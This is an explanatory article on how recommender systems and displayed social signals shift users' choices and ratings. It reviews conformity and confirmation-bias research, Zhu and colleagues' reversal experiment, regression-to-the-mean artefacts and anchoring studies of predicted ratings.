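# How recommender systems shift users' opinions through conformity and confirmation bias

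## What are recommender systems, conformity and confirmation bias?

Recommender systems are software that selects or ranks items for a user, usually by predicting from past behaviour what that user will choose or engage with. Online shops use them to order products, video services to suggest films, and social media companies to fill feeds. Most of these services also display social signals, which are visible traces of other people's preferences, such as average star ratings, vote counts, like counts and comments. People who see these signals often revise their own choices, and sometimes reverse them.

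Mira is shopping in an online bookshop. She has compared two novels and picked one when the page shows her that most buyers chose the other. *To Switch or Not To Switch* (Zhu, Huberman and Luon, 2011) starts from a similar scene and describes two psychological processes that pull in opposite directions. Conformity, the tendency to change one's judgement or behaviour toward that of other people, moves Mira toward the novel most buyers chose. Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, weigh and remember information in ways that favour what one already believes, holds her to her first choice. If she switches, she may still think the first novel is better. Much of the argument over recommender systems and public opinion concerns this difference between what people choose and what they believe.

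### How a recommender system works

One of the oldest methods is collaborative filtering, which predicts one user's taste from the ratings of users with similar taste. Suppose the bookshop's software has to predict how Mira would rate Novel D, which she has not read. It holds these ratings, out of five:

| Reader | Novel A | Novel B | Novel C | Novel D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mira | 5 | 3 | 1 | ? |
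| Tom | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Lena | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Raj | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

The software first subtracts each reader's average rating from their ratings of A, B and C, so that generous and harsh raters can be compared. Every average here is 3, so Mira's ratings become +2, 0 and −2. The software then measures how closely each other reader's pattern matches hers, usually with a correlation, which runs from 1 (the same likes and dislikes) to −1 (exactly opposite ones). Tom scores 1 because his ratings rise and fall with Mira's, even though they are less extreme. Lena scores 0.5 and Raj −1.

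Then comes the prediction. Tom put Novel D two points above his average, and Lena and Raj each put it one point below theirs. The software multiplies each of these deviations by the reader's similarity to Mira, adds up the results, divides by the total size of the similarities and adds Mira's own average:

3 + (1 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) + (−1) × (−1)) / (1 + 0.5 + 1) = 4

Raj's low rating raises the prediction because Raj tends to dislike what Mira likes. The calculation uses no information about the novels' content.

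Large services have millions of users, most of whom have rated almost nothing, so their engineers predict what people will like mainly from clicks, purchases and viewing time. They train models that learn a compact description of each user and each item instead of comparing users one by one. A click is weaker evidence of opinion than a rating, because it shows only that someone chose an item the software had put in front of them, and people click on many things they turn out to dislike.

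The small table also shows the two ways a recommender system can influence a person's opinion. First, the software selects what Mira sees. Its predicted rating of 4 puts Novel D near the top of her list, and a novel that never reaches the list has little chance of winning her over. This can happen without her knowing that Tom exists. Second, the page may display what others think. The plain average of the other three readers' ratings of Novel D is 3, so Mira could find the book at the top of her list with a lukewarm average beside it. The same ratings would then influence her in opposite directions.

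Zhu and colleagues describe online recommender systems as a combination of personalised recommendations and reports of other people's opinions. The experiments on conformity deal almost entirely with the display of those opinions. An experimenter who shows people an invented vote count learns how they respond to the count, but very little about what would have happened if the item had never been shown.

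### Conformity

The psychologist Solomon Asch devised the classic experiments on conformity. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes a version in which seven to nine male students sat in a classroom for a supposed test of visual judgement. The experimenter held up a card with one vertical line and a second card with three, and each student said aloud which of the three matched the single line. The task was easy, since the two wrong lines were off by at least three quarters of an inch. But all the students except one were working with Asch, and they had instructions to give the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 rounds. The remaining student answered near the end, so on those rounds he heard most of the others contradict what he could see.

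Asch asked 123 students to match lines by length after they heard a majority give the wrong answer. People normally make mistakes on this task less than 1% of the time, but these students gave the majority's wrong answer in 36.8% of their selections. About a quarter never went along with the majority, while some did nearly every time.

Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, used a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) to combine 133 repetitions of the experiment from 17 countries, with 4,627 participants. Participants followed the majority on 29% of the trials in which the majority was wrong, and the rate in single experiments ranged from 0% to 60%. The 25% often quoted from this meta-analysis is the rate for only the experiments that used Asch's 1956 lines exactly and had actors in the room. Bond and Smith also found that conformity in the United States had declined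 since the 1950s, and that it tended to be higher in collectivist countries, where people give more weight to the goals of the group.

These figures are also shares of trials, not of people. Zhu and colleagues, for instance, mistakenly cite the meta-analysis as showing that 25% of participants conformed. The share of people who yield at least once is far larger, about three quarters in Asch's own sample. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* (Capuano and Chekroun, 2024), which covers 48 articles published since 2004, includes both kinds of figure. One recent replication of Asch produced a conformity rate of 33%, close to his, and another, in Bosnia and Herzegovina, found that 59% of participants conformed at least once. Both results are compatible with the same underlying behaviour.

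The standard explanation of why people conform distinguishes two kinds of influence, and comes from Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard's 1955 paper *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. Normative influence leads people to conform to the positive expectations of another person or group, to gain approval or avoid disapproval. Informational influence leads people to accept what others report "as evidence about reality", because the others may well be right. Deutsch and Gerard reran Asch's task with partitions and buttons, so that students could not see one another. Errors fell but did not vanish, as one would expect if both influences had been at work.

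Mira's case looks mainly informational. She will never meet the other buyers, and nobody is watching what she buys, but several hundred people may have noticed something about the novel that she missed. If the majority were her own reading group, she would also want their approval. Zhu and colleagues concede that the two motives are hard to separate, in theory and in experiments.

In 1955, Deutsch and Gerard imagined someone who judges which of two lines is longer and then gets a different answer from a measuring instrument that this person believes is infallible. The person might well change their mind because they trust the instrument, rather than to gain anyone's approval. A predicted rating on a screen can influence a reader in the same way, even when the reader sees no majority opinion.

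### Confirmation bias

The best-known demonstration of the opposing tendency, confirmation bias, involved no social pressure. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960), the London psychologist Peter Wason gave 29 psychology students the numbers 2, 4, 6 and told them that the three followed a simple rule. To find the rule, the students wrote down triplets of their own, with a reason for each, and Wason told them after every triplet whether it fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only once they felt highly confident.

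The rule students had to guess was any three numbers in increasing order. A student who suspects "numbers going up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24 will be told both times that the numbers fit. This can continue indefinitely, because any three numbers going up by two are also in increasing order. The student can only discover the mistake by trying a triplet that breaks the suspected rule, such as 1, 2, 9.

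Six students got the rule right at their first announcement, 22 announced a wrong one, and one never announced any. The six had tried eight triplets on average before announcing a rule, compared with fewer than four for the 22. For each triplet that fitted their working ideas, the six tried an average of 1.79 that clashed with them, compared with 0.24 for the 22. Even after Wason told students that their rule was wrong, the next triplet they tried still fitted that rule more than half the time.

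Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, the standard review, defines the term as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour what people already believe or expect, or a hypothesis they are testing. This selectivity is usually unwitting, and Nickerson does not count a barrister's deliberate presentation of one side of a case as the bias. He distinguishes a motivated form, in which people protect a belief they want to keep, from an unmotivated form, in which they have no stake in the answer but still look mainly for support. Wason's students had no stake in the rule behind 2, 4, 6, so they show the unmotivated form. Someone who has just chosen a novel, or has argued for a policy in public, is closer to the motivated one. Nickerson reads the evidence as showing that once people have taken a position, their main purpose becomes defending it, however evenly they weighed things beforehand.

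Nickerson reports an objection that Norman Wetherick made to Wason's experiment in 1962, that a triplet does not show why a student chose it. A student who tries 3, 5, 7 may be looking for support for "numbers going up by two", or may be trying to rule out "consecutive even numbers". This weakens any claim that the students wanted to be proved right, but it has much less effect on the observation that most of them stopped testing too early and announced a wrong rule with high confidence.

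A bigger limitation here is that Wason's students generated their own evidence, whereas software selects much of what people see on a shopping page or feed. A system that picks items because they resemble earlier choices can keep showing a user confirming examples, like 8, 10, 12 in Wason's task, even if the user has no bias. Wason's result therefore shows how people test an idea on their own, but it does not measure how firmly they hold an opinion when they see other people's ratings without asking for them.

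Zhu and colleagues attribute that firmness to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort a person feels when two thoughts clash, such as "I chose this novel" and "nearly everyone prefers the other one". Leon Festinger, who set out the theory in 1957, held that this discomfort drives people to remove the clash, for example by favouring information that agrees with a choice they have already made.

Experimental support for dissonance theory is weaker than the theory's fame suggests. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran one of its classic tests in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants. Some participants wrote an essay against their own view after being reminded that they were free to refuse, and others wrote one because the experimenter told them to. The theory predicts that people who felt free to refuse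 should shift further toward what they had written, since they cannot blame anyone else for it, but they did not. Writing against their own view did shift participants' attitudes compared with writing a neutral essay, so acting against an opinion seems to affect it, but it is now in doubt whether dissonance is the reason. The test also involved essays, not purchases, so it doesn't show how Mira will feel about her novel.

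### What counts as a change of opinion

Asch began his 1955 article with a criticism of earlier research that also applies to many recommender experiments. In those studies, students stated their preferences, then stated them again later after hearing what authorities or a large group of their peers preferred. The experimenters had often made up the consensus. Many students moved toward it, and Asch asked whether they had changed their opinions or whether the victories were "scored only on paper", with students giving the answers they thought good subjects ought to give.

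At least four things can count as an opinion shift in this literature. The weakest is a different click. If Mira opens Novel D because it sits at the top of the page, she may have no view of it yet. A different rating is closer to an opinion, but someone who gives four stars instead of three may be using the scale differently or trying not to stand out. A reversed choice seems stronger still, but people who were nearly indifferent the first time sometimes pick the other item on a second showing without any prompting. For this reason, the pairwise-choice experiment by Zhu and colleagues included a group who chose again without any information about others. The fourth, a changed private view that lasts after the social signal has gone, is what most people mean by a changed opinion.

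Psychologists call outward agreement compliance, and a lasting change of private opinion conversion. When Asch interviewed his students afterwards, he found that either can occur without the other. Many who went along with the group complied without converting. They gave the wrong answer even though they suspected that the others were "sheep" following the first person to answer, or had all fallen for an optical illusion. Some of those who held out had come to believe that the majority was correct, but kept dissenting because they felt obliged to report what they saw. Anyone judging by the answers alone would have been wrong about what both groups believed.

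Theorists disagree about whether majorities change people's private opinions. Serge Moscovici, whose account Bond and Smith summarise, argued that majorities produce compliance, in which people accept the majority view in public but keep their own in private. Textbooks tend to tie the outcome to the type of influence. BCcampus' open textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming* describes informational influence as normally leading to private acceptance, a real change of opinion. If that is right, average star ratings from strangers should change people's opinions more deeply than disapproval from classmates.

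One experiment suggests that even a real private change may not last. Huang, Kendrick and Yu (2014), in *Conformity to the opinions of other people*, had Chinese college students rate the attractiveness of faces, told them how a peer group had supposedly rated each one, and collected new ratings after one day, three days, seven days or three months. The students' ratings moved toward the group's and stayed there for up to three days, but the effect was gone by seven days. The change lasted beyond the moment of pressure, which counts against pure compliance, but it faded too soon to count as conversion. Three days is not a general limit, though, because the students were rating photographs of strangers and had little reason to think about them again, whereas a person may meet the same signal in a feed every morning.

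So a rise in clicks does not establish that users' beliefs have changed. Beliefs can also change without any sign in the service's logs, as when a user's view of a politician shifts after weeks of reading other people's comments but they keep clicking on the same headlines. To establish that a social signal changed a private opinion, an experimenter has to ask users again later, in private and with the signal hidden, and compare their answers with those of people who never saw it. This is slower and more expensive than counting clicks.

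## How often do people reverse a choice after seeing what others chose?

Lasting private changes of opinion are hard to measure, so many experimenters measure reversed choices instead. Zhu and colleagues had people choose between two pictures, falsely told them that most people preferred the other one, and had them choose again. They attribute 22.4 percentage points of the reversals to the majority when people chose again after a short delay, and 14.1 points when they chose again immediately. The first figure is fairly reliable, but the second includes people who would have switched anyway, so the two aren't directly comparable.

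### The experiment with babies and loveseats

Zhu and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. They advertised the study as an opinion survey and paid $0.35 for each valid response. Some participants compared photographs of babies and chose which one "looks cuter on a baby product label". The others compared loveseats (two-person sofas) and picked the one they would suggest to a close friend.

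Each person worked through 23 or 24 pairs of pictures, and four of the comparisons counted toward the result. Participants first chose alone, then saw the same two pictures again with a count of how many other people preferred each. In those four comparisons, Zhu and colleagues made up the counts so that the majority opposed the participant's first choice by 2, 5, 10 or 20 to 1. A 2 to 1 majority might appear as 103 people against 51, and a 20 to 1 majority as 181 against 9. Most of the other pairs were filler, some with neutral or supportive counts, which made the pattern of disagreement harder to spot.

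The researchers also varied when the second choice came. In the immediate condition, it came right after the first. In the delayed condition, it came an average of 11.5 pairs later, with the two pictures in swapped positions. Participants took an average of 6.6 seconds per decision, so this delay lasted a little over a minute. A control group followed the delayed schedule but never saw the counts.

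Zhu and colleagues describe the delay as a way to weaken confirmation bias. A person who picked the left-hand loveseat a few seconds ago knows that picking the other one would contradict that choice. After a minute of looking at other loveseats, the contradiction is less obvious.

The researchers collected 600 responses and kept 433. They dropped 37 responses from 12 people who had taken part more than once, 22 incomplete responses, one from a person who did not meet the entry requirements, and 107 that failed what they called an honesty test. This test showed the same pair of pictures twice in a row with their positions swapped, and anyone who chose a different picture the second time failed.

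| Condition | Second choice | Others' preferences shown | Responses collected | Responses kept | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Directly after the first | Yes | 240 | 147 | 14.1% |
| Delayed | About 11.5 pairs later | Yes | 240 | 190 | 32.5% |
| Control | About 11.5 pairs later | No | 120 | 96 | 10.1% |

### What the 22.4 points mean

The reversal rate is the share of repeated choices in which a person picks the option they first rejected. Zhu and colleagues at one point describe their 14.1% rate as the percentage of people who reversed, but 14.1% of their 147 participants would be 20.7 people. The participants made 588 critical choices in total, and 83 reversals out of 588 gives 14.1%.

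The control group reversed 10.1% of their choices without learning what anyone else chose. This baseline comes from indifference, forgetting and inattention. The rate in the delayed condition was 32.5%, or 22.4 points higher, so nearly a third of the delayed reversals would probably have happened without the counts. Seeing the counts led people to reverse about a quarter of the choices they would otherwise have kept (22.4 out of 89.9), assuming it never stopped anyone from switching. The test statistic that Zhu and colleagues report implies a margin of error of about seven points either way. Results for babies and loveseats did not differ significantly.

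A baseline reversal rate of 10% can arise in very different ways. People may mildly prefer one picture in every pair and pick it 95% of the time, so their first and second choices differ in 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%, of pairs. Or they may have a firm preference in four pairs out of five and none in the fifth, where they choose at random and switch pictures half the time.

In this second case, the counts could raise the reversal rate by ten points, to 20%, if every indifferent person followed the majority. The observed rate was 32.5%, so about 12 points would still have to come from people who did prefer their first choice.

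Reversals rose and then fell as the majority grew, so a majority of 20 to 1 was no more effective than one of 5 or 10 to 1. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people resist when a lopsided majority seems to threaten their freedom, or that they want their own vote to count for more. But the fall may be due to chance. They report no significance test for it, and each ratio was tested with one choice from each of 337 people, so two ratios would need to differ by six or seven percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. In the preprint, Zhu and colleagues wrote that people "are" most likely to reverse when they face a moderate majority, but in the abstract of the 2014 journal version they wrote that people "seem to be".

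### The immediate condition

The preprint's abstract presents 22.4% and 14.1% as the same kind of quantity, but only the 22.4% has had a baseline subtracted. No control group made an immediate second choice without seeing counts, so Zhu and colleagues tested the 14.1% against zero. Zero is the right baseline only if nobody changes their mind or misclicks within a few seconds.

In Zhu and colleagues' honesty test, 107 of the roughly 540 responses left after the other exclusions, about a fifth, failed because the person chose differently on an immediate repeat. Many of these people were probably clicking at random or always on the same side, but Zhu and colleagues concede that the test might also have excluded people who had honest second thoughts. Removing both groups should make the baseline reversal rate for the immediate condition small. If it were 4%, for example, the majority's effect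 would be about 10 percentage points.

The test also removed people unevenly. The researchers kept 79% of the responses in the delayed condition and 80% in the control condition, but only 61% in the immediate condition. They attribute the difference to boredom, because the immediate condition repeated pairs back to back. The people left in that condition were the more consistent ones, who probably reverse their choices less often.

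The immediate condition would have had to keep 43 more people to match the delayed one. If those 43 had reversed half of their choices, as people choosing at random would, the immediate rate would be 22% instead of 14.1%, still ten points below the delayed rate. People therefore probably do reverse more after a delay, but the size of the difference is very uncertain. The comparison between the delayed and control conditions is much more reliable because their exclusions were nearly equal.

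### Slow decisions and shaky choices

Zhu and colleagues also found that people who took longer over their first choice were more likely to reverse it, while age and gender did not predict reversal. In their regression, taking one standard deviation longer than average predicted about 38% higher odds of reversal, which would turn a 25% chance into about 32%. They call decision time nearly as good a predictor as people's own reports of how much others influenced them. That comparison is loose, because the coefficient for decision time is per standard deviation and the other is apparently per point on a five-point scale.

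The researchers explain the result with Leon Festinger's idea that people rely more on others when the evidence is unclear. Someone who hesitates probably finds the two pictures about equally good, and so gives more weight to what others prefer.

Zhu and colleagues found that people reverse slow choices more often. It is plausible that slow deciders are more open to influence, but the regression compares only the immediate and delayed conditions, and participants in both saw the counts. A person torn between two loveseats will also switch more often without seeing anyone else's opinion. To test whether slow deciders are more open to influence, Zhu and colleagues would have had to check whether the gap between the delayed and control conditions widens with decision time.

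Another entry in the same table looks like a mistake. The condition variable has a coefficient of 1.26, and its label assigns the value 1 to the immediate condition, which would make the odds of reversal about 3.5 times higher when people chose again at once. But according to the reported rates, the odds were about 2.9 times higher after the delay. Swapping the two labels would bring the table and the rates into rough agreement. The abstract of the 2014 version repeats the 22.4% and 14.1% figures, so the error is most likely in the label.

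### How far the result generalises

People have weak preferences about baby photographs and strangers' sofas, and they lose nothing by changing them. Half of the decisions took less than 4.25 seconds. Someone who has spent a week comparing real sofas, or ten years voting for the same party, should be less likely to change their mind.

Of the 433 participants, 57% were in India and 25% in the United States, and the rest came from more than 34 other countries. Bond and Smith's meta-analysis found more conformity in collectivist countries, so a purely American sample might have reversed its choices less often. The regression included age and gender but not country, so it did not test this.

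The experiment did not involve a full recommender system, since no software predicted what participants would like. When Zhu and colleagues presented the work at the 2012 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, they had changed "Recommender Systems" in the subtitle to the more accurate "Online Choices". They also never asked participants to choose again with the counts hidden, so the reversals may have been compliance rather than changes of opinion.

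### Why every reversal study needs a baseline

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people switched 42.9% of the time when an AI system's suggestion disagreed with their first choice. Some of them would have switched on a second look with no suggestion at all, but without a control group we can't tell how many. Comparisons between groups in the same experiment are less exposed to this problem, because any tendency to switch spontaneously was presumably similar in all of them. Compared with people who got no explanation, those who also read a text explanation of which factors had weighed most in the suggestion had 6.5 times the odds of switching. Those who saw the same content as a bar chart had 4.9 times the odds.

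In *Social network structure modulates neural activities underlying group norm processing*, Han, Han and colleagues (2024) showed 27 students from one class 60 pictures of exercise, such as swimming and strength training, and asked them to rate from 0 to 9 how willing they would be to do it. The students then rated the pictures again while the researchers recorded their brain activity. For half of the pictures, they also saw what they believed was the class average, which the researchers had set one to three points above or below each student's own first rating. The other half, shown without an average, served as a baseline.

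Students changed 34.57% of their ratings when they saw their classmates' supposed average and 24.32% when they did not. The difference of about 10 percentage points is statistically significant (p = 0.016). Attributing the full 34.57% to the influence of classmates would overstate that influence more than threefold.

The baseline here is more than twice the one in the picture experiment. Moving from a 6 to a 7 on a ten-point scale takes a smaller change of opinion than preferring a different sofa, so researchers cannot use the baseline from one task for another.

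One advantage of ratings over paired choices is that a change has a direction. Han and colleagues classify 72.6% of trials as conforming, meaning that students moved toward the class average. Students changed only about a third of their ratings, so the 72.6% must be a share of those changes. Even if the class average had no influence, somewhat more than half of the changes would be expected to go toward it, because of a statistical effect that is easy to mistake for conformity.

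### Regression to the mean

Unusually high or low measurements are often partly due to luck, so a second measurement tends to be closer to the average. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Yu and Chen (2015) illustrate it with blood pressure in *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology*. Patients with extreme first readings tend to have less extreme second ones, even without treatment.

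Ordinary variation in a person's ratings can look like conformity in a common type of experiment. A participant rates the attractiveness of a face from 1 to 8, sees a group rating that the computer has set one to three points higher or lower, and later rates the face again. Suppose Mira, the bookshop customer, usually rates a certain face a 6 but this time gives it an 8. Because 8 is the top of the scale, the computer has to show her a lower group rating, and it shows a 6. Half an hour later she gives the face her usual 6. The analyst records that she moved two points toward the group, although she would have done so anyway.

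The reverse happens at the bottom of the scale, where the group rating can only be higher than the participant's own. In the middle, the computer is as likely to set the group rating above the participant's as below it, so the artefact largely disappears.

Yu and Chen demonstrated the problem with an experiment in which conformity was impossible. Thirteen students rated 280 photographs of women's faces. After each rating, Yu and Chen told them that the average rating of 200 other students was on the screen, hidden inside a black box. The computer assigned a group rating to each face but never displayed it. Thirty minutes later, the students rated all the faces again.

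The standard analysis indicated a strong conformity effect (p < 0.001), even though the students had never seen the numbers they appeared to move toward. The effect vanished when Yu and Chen compared only faces with similar first ratings (p = 0.845), and also when they added the first rating to the regression. The sample was tiny, but the demonstration does not depend on its size, because the true effect was known to be zero.

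Some of the conformity in such experiments is real. Schnuerch, Schnuerch and Gibbons (2015), in *Assessing and correcting for regression toward the mean in deviance-induced social conformity*, ran the face task with 54 female students at the University of Bonn. Half of them saw a group rating after each of their own, and the other half never did. Both halves appeared to move toward the group, with an effect size (on a scale from 0 to 1) of 0.66 among students who saw group ratings and 0.50 among those who did not. The difference was significant, so the artefact was large but did not account for the whole effect.

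Schnuerch and colleagues also had a reservation about Yu and Chen's remedy of adjusting for the first rating, since people may pay most attention to the group just after giving an extreme rating. If so, the adjustment will also remove some real conformity. Schnuerch and colleagues instead used the students who saw no group ratings to work out how much a rating normally drifts from any given starting point, and subtracted that drift from the changes in the other half of the students. *Neural Mechanisms Involved in Social Conformity and Psychopathic Traits* applies the same correction to ratings of trustworthiness.

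Huang, Kendrick and Yu found that the effect of group ratings was short-lived. Regression to the mean cannot by itself explain this, because it does not fade over time.

Paired choices have a cruder version of the same problem. In the picture experiment, the invented majority always backed the rejected picture, so every switch, even an accidental click, counted as a move toward the majority. The direction of a switch therefore can't distinguish conformity from chance, which is why the 96 people in the control group matter so much.

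### Later experiments

Nobody seems to have published an exact repeat of the picture experiment. Szymanski, Cross and colleagues (2025) ran the closest recent study, *An experimental study of the influence of anonymous information on social media*. They recruited a nationally representative sample of 300 people in the United States and registered their main hypothesis in advance. Participants chose one of four descriptions, such as "flower" or "map", for each of ten Rorschach inkblots. They also rated their confidence and wrote a comment to explain each choice.

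Two weeks later, 242 of them returned and judged the same inkblots again, in four randomly assigned groups. One group saw nothing new, and another saw their own earlier comments. The other two groups each saw five comments by other participants, which favoured the most popular description in one group and the second most popular in the other.

Compared with the group that saw nothing new, participants who read comments for the most popular description had 2.37 times the odds of choosing it. For the second most popular description, the odds were 4.34 times as high. Based on the study's regression table, a typical participant who had first chosen the most popular description had about an 11% chance of switching to the second most popular with no comments, and about a 34% chance with five comments in its favour. This increase of about 24 points is close to the 22.4 in the picture experiment,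 which used counts instead of comments and a gap of a minute instead of two weeks.

The same table implies that many people see something different in an inkblot after two weeks. Even without comments, a typical participant who had started with one of the two least popular descriptions had a 47% chance of moving to one of the two most popular.

The odds of changing a description were 0.63 times as high for people who saw their own comments as for people who saw nothing new. A reminder of an earlier choice therefore makes people less likely to change it, even when no majority disagrees with them. In Zhu and colleagues' picture experiment, participants may have reversed more after a minute partly because they had forgotten what they chose, but the experiment cannot separate forgetting from a weaker wish to be consistent.

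Among people who had first chosen one of the two popular descriptions, those who felt more confident in their choice were less likely to switch when the comments favoured the other one. This fits the finding on slow decisions, with the advantage that Szymanski and colleagues asked about confidence directly.

Szymanski and colleagues also argue that anonymous comments could change the results of elections. In the group that read comments supporting the second most popular description, that description overtook the favourite on seven of the ten inkblots. But they chose inkblots for their ambiguity, and most voters have firmer views about candidates than about inkblots.

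*The Crowd Classification Problem* (2021) describes a test with simulated participants in which people answered a question, saw the others' answers and could then revise their own. 30% switched when most of the others disagreed with them, 7% when the others split evenly, and 4% when most agreed. More than half switched when nine out of ten others disagreed. The 7% is only a rough baseline, because an even split also gives people information, but the 23-point gap between it and the 30% is again close to Zhu and colleagues' figure.

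These similar numbers come from different kinds of question, and the kind of question should matter. Dvorak and Fischbacher (2024) found that people followed their own preferences in a task about taste but relied on what they learned from others in a task with a correct answer. *Conformist Bias in an Information Seeking Situation* reports two experiments, with 116 and 157 participants, who answered yes/no questions before and after seeing how others had answered. In both, people conformed on questions with a fixed correct answer. If other people's choices normally have little effect on matters of taste, a 22-point effect on baby pictures suggests that many participants had hardly any preference between the two.

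A real website also differs from experiments that invent a majority in that most of its users already agree with the real one. If 70% of buyers prefer one novel and 30% prefer another, and the shop displays these figures, only the 30% see a majority against them. If those buyers switch at the laboratory rate of 22.4%, and nobody else switches, the leading novel's share rises from 70% to just under 77%.

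*From preference to dominance* supports this on a much larger scale, with a model fitted to 294,703 choices that 20,480 people made between two options. In almost all the experiments it covers, social influence could substantially strengthen the preference that was already dominant. In a smaller set, the less popular option could also end up ahead.

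## Do people move their own ratings toward a rating the system shows?

Besides showing what other buyers chose, many services show users the rating the software predicts they will give. When researchers altered these predictions in laboratory experiments, people's own ratings moved toward the altered predictions by roughly a sixth to a third of a point for every point of error added. On a real film site, where users stated their expectations on a later visit when the prediction was not visible, the average shift was too small to detect.

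### Re-rating films

*Is Seeing Believing?* (Cosley, Lam and colleagues, 2003) reports the first well-known test, which took place on MovieLens, a site that recommends films based on users' ratings. The researchers asked users to re-rate films. Some users saw no prediction. Others saw a "predicted" rating that was really their own earlier rating, which the researchers had either left unchanged or moved by one point.

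When the system showed no prediction, people repeated their earlier rating about 60% of the time, according to *Explanations and Interface Variations*, a University of Michigan lecture on the study (Sami, 2009). They changed it the other 40% of the time, which is equivalent to the baseline reversals in a paired-choice experiment. People who saw an accurate prediction were more consistent, perhaps because it reminded them of their earlier opinion.

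Cosley and colleagues found that when a system raised or lowered the predicted rating it showed for a film, users tended to shift their own earlier ratings in the same direction. They also found that users could detect systems that manipulated predictions. Both can be true, since a person may accept one odd prediction about a film they only half remember and still lose trust in the system after seeing several.

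Cosley and colleagues worried that a manipulator could profit from this shift in ratings, and that the software would then learn from the shifted ratings. Their experiment could not show whether a prediction changes how much people like a film, because users were recalling films they had seen some time ago. Someone who barely remembers a film may reasonably treat the predicted rating as a clue to their past opinion.

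### Television episodes and jokes

Gediminas Adomavicius and three colleagues avoided the problem of memory by having people rate things they had just watched or read. They described three experiments in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2011) and published the work in a journal as *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013).

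In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known situation comedy and rated it from 1 to 5. Most read that a recommender system had predicted they would rate it 1.5 or 4.5, but the researchers had invented both numbers. Some saw the number before the episode and others afterwards, just before they gave their rating. Some of those who saw it beforehand also read that the system was in an early stage of development and that the prediction was tentative. A control group of 29 saw no prediction and gave the episode 3.22 on average.

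The second experiment used a working recommender system. It collected 197 people's ratings of programmes they knew, then used collaborative filtering to pick an episode of a show they had not seen, with a predicted rating between 2.5 and 3.5. Participants saw the true prediction, a prediction raised or lowered by 1.5 points, or no prediction.

In the third experiment, 61 people rated 50 jokes so that the software could learn their taste, and then rated 40 more with a predicted rating beside each joke. The researchers had raised or lowered 30 of those predictions by 0.5 to 1.5 points.

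| Items rated | Predictions compared | Gap between the resulting average ratings | Shift per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitcom, number shown before viewing | 4.5 and 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Sitcom, number shown after viewing | 4.5 and 1.5 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Sitcom, number described as tentative | 4.5 and 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Episode chosen by the software | True prediction plus 1.5 and minus 1.5 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
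| Jokes | True prediction plus 1.5 and minus 1.5 | 1.06 | 0.35 |

The last column divides each gap by the three points that separated the two predictions. For the jokes, Adomavicius and colleagues reported the same figure of 0.35 and found that the shift grew steadily with the size of the alteration. A prediction that is one point too high would therefore raise the average joke rating by about a third of a point. The correlation between the alteration and the shift in a person's ratings averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87 across participants, so some barely followed the predictions.

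Raised and lowered numbers were assigned to participants or jokes at random, so regression to the mean should be the same in both groups and is not a problem here.

Showing people the system's real predictions did not change their ratings on average. In the second experiment, people who saw the real prediction rated the episode 0.13 points above it, compared with 0.14 points for people who saw no prediction. The distortion in average ratings therefore comes from errors in the displayed number, and a system that is right on average should distort them little.

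The effect persists even when people have just seen the item. It was about as large when the prediction appeared after the episode as when it appeared before, so the prediction probably did not work by changing how people experienced the episode. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that the prediction influences people while they are deciding on their rating. Each participant rated the sitcom once, with the prediction fresh in mind, so the experiment cannot show whether it changed their opinion of the sitcom or only the rating they gave.

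### Anchoring or conformity

These results may have nothing to do with conformity. In an experiment that Adomavicius and colleagues describe, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people to estimate quantities such as the number of African countries in the United Nations. People's estimates moved toward the number on the wheel, although they believed the number was random. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to make estimates closer to a number one has just seen, whether or not it comes from other people.

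A predicted rating is somewhere between a random number and a social signal. Mira's predicted 4 for Novel D comes from other readers' ratings, but she sees only the result. She may treat it as evidence about her own taste, which would be informational influence, or she may rate the book close to 4 simply because that number is on her mind.

One way to separate these explanations is to show people the same rating but change how reliable they are told it is. If the rating were purely an anchor, it should have the same effect even when people have reason to distrust it. In the sitcom experiment, calling the prediction tentative cut the gap from 0.70 to 0.25, and the smaller gap was not statistically significant. Adomavicius and colleagues (2013) therefore call the influence "not a purely numerical or priming-based effect".

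The sitcom data support that conclusion only weakly. One gap is significant and the other is not, but that does not establish that the two gaps differ. Based on the averages and spreads in the 2011 paper, the difference between them is 0.45 points with a margin of error of about 0.7, so it could easily be due to chance. The paper also gives the effect of the tentative prediction as 0.16 standard deviations, but the same averages and spreads yield 0.27. The tentative prediction may well have had a small effect that groups of about 30 people were too small to detect.

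Experiments on what people will pay provide better evidence that they treat predictions as information. *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments in which people said what they would pay for digital songs. They offered more for songs with higher displayed ratings, even when the researchers had assigned the ratings at random, and even when participants had to listen to the song before pricing it. A star rating isn't a price, so participants had to use it to judge what the song was worth rather than just repeat the number they had seen. They may still have been trusting the software rather than conforming to other people.

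*Anchoring Bias in Online Voting* (2012) instead looks for anchoring without a social signal. It uses ratings from MovieLens and a similar site, WikiLens, neither of which showed users other people's votes in the data. Users tended to give a high rating after a high one and a low rating after a low one, as if their own last rating were the anchor. But this could also happen because people often rate several films by the same director or in the same series one after another, and tend to like or dislike them together.

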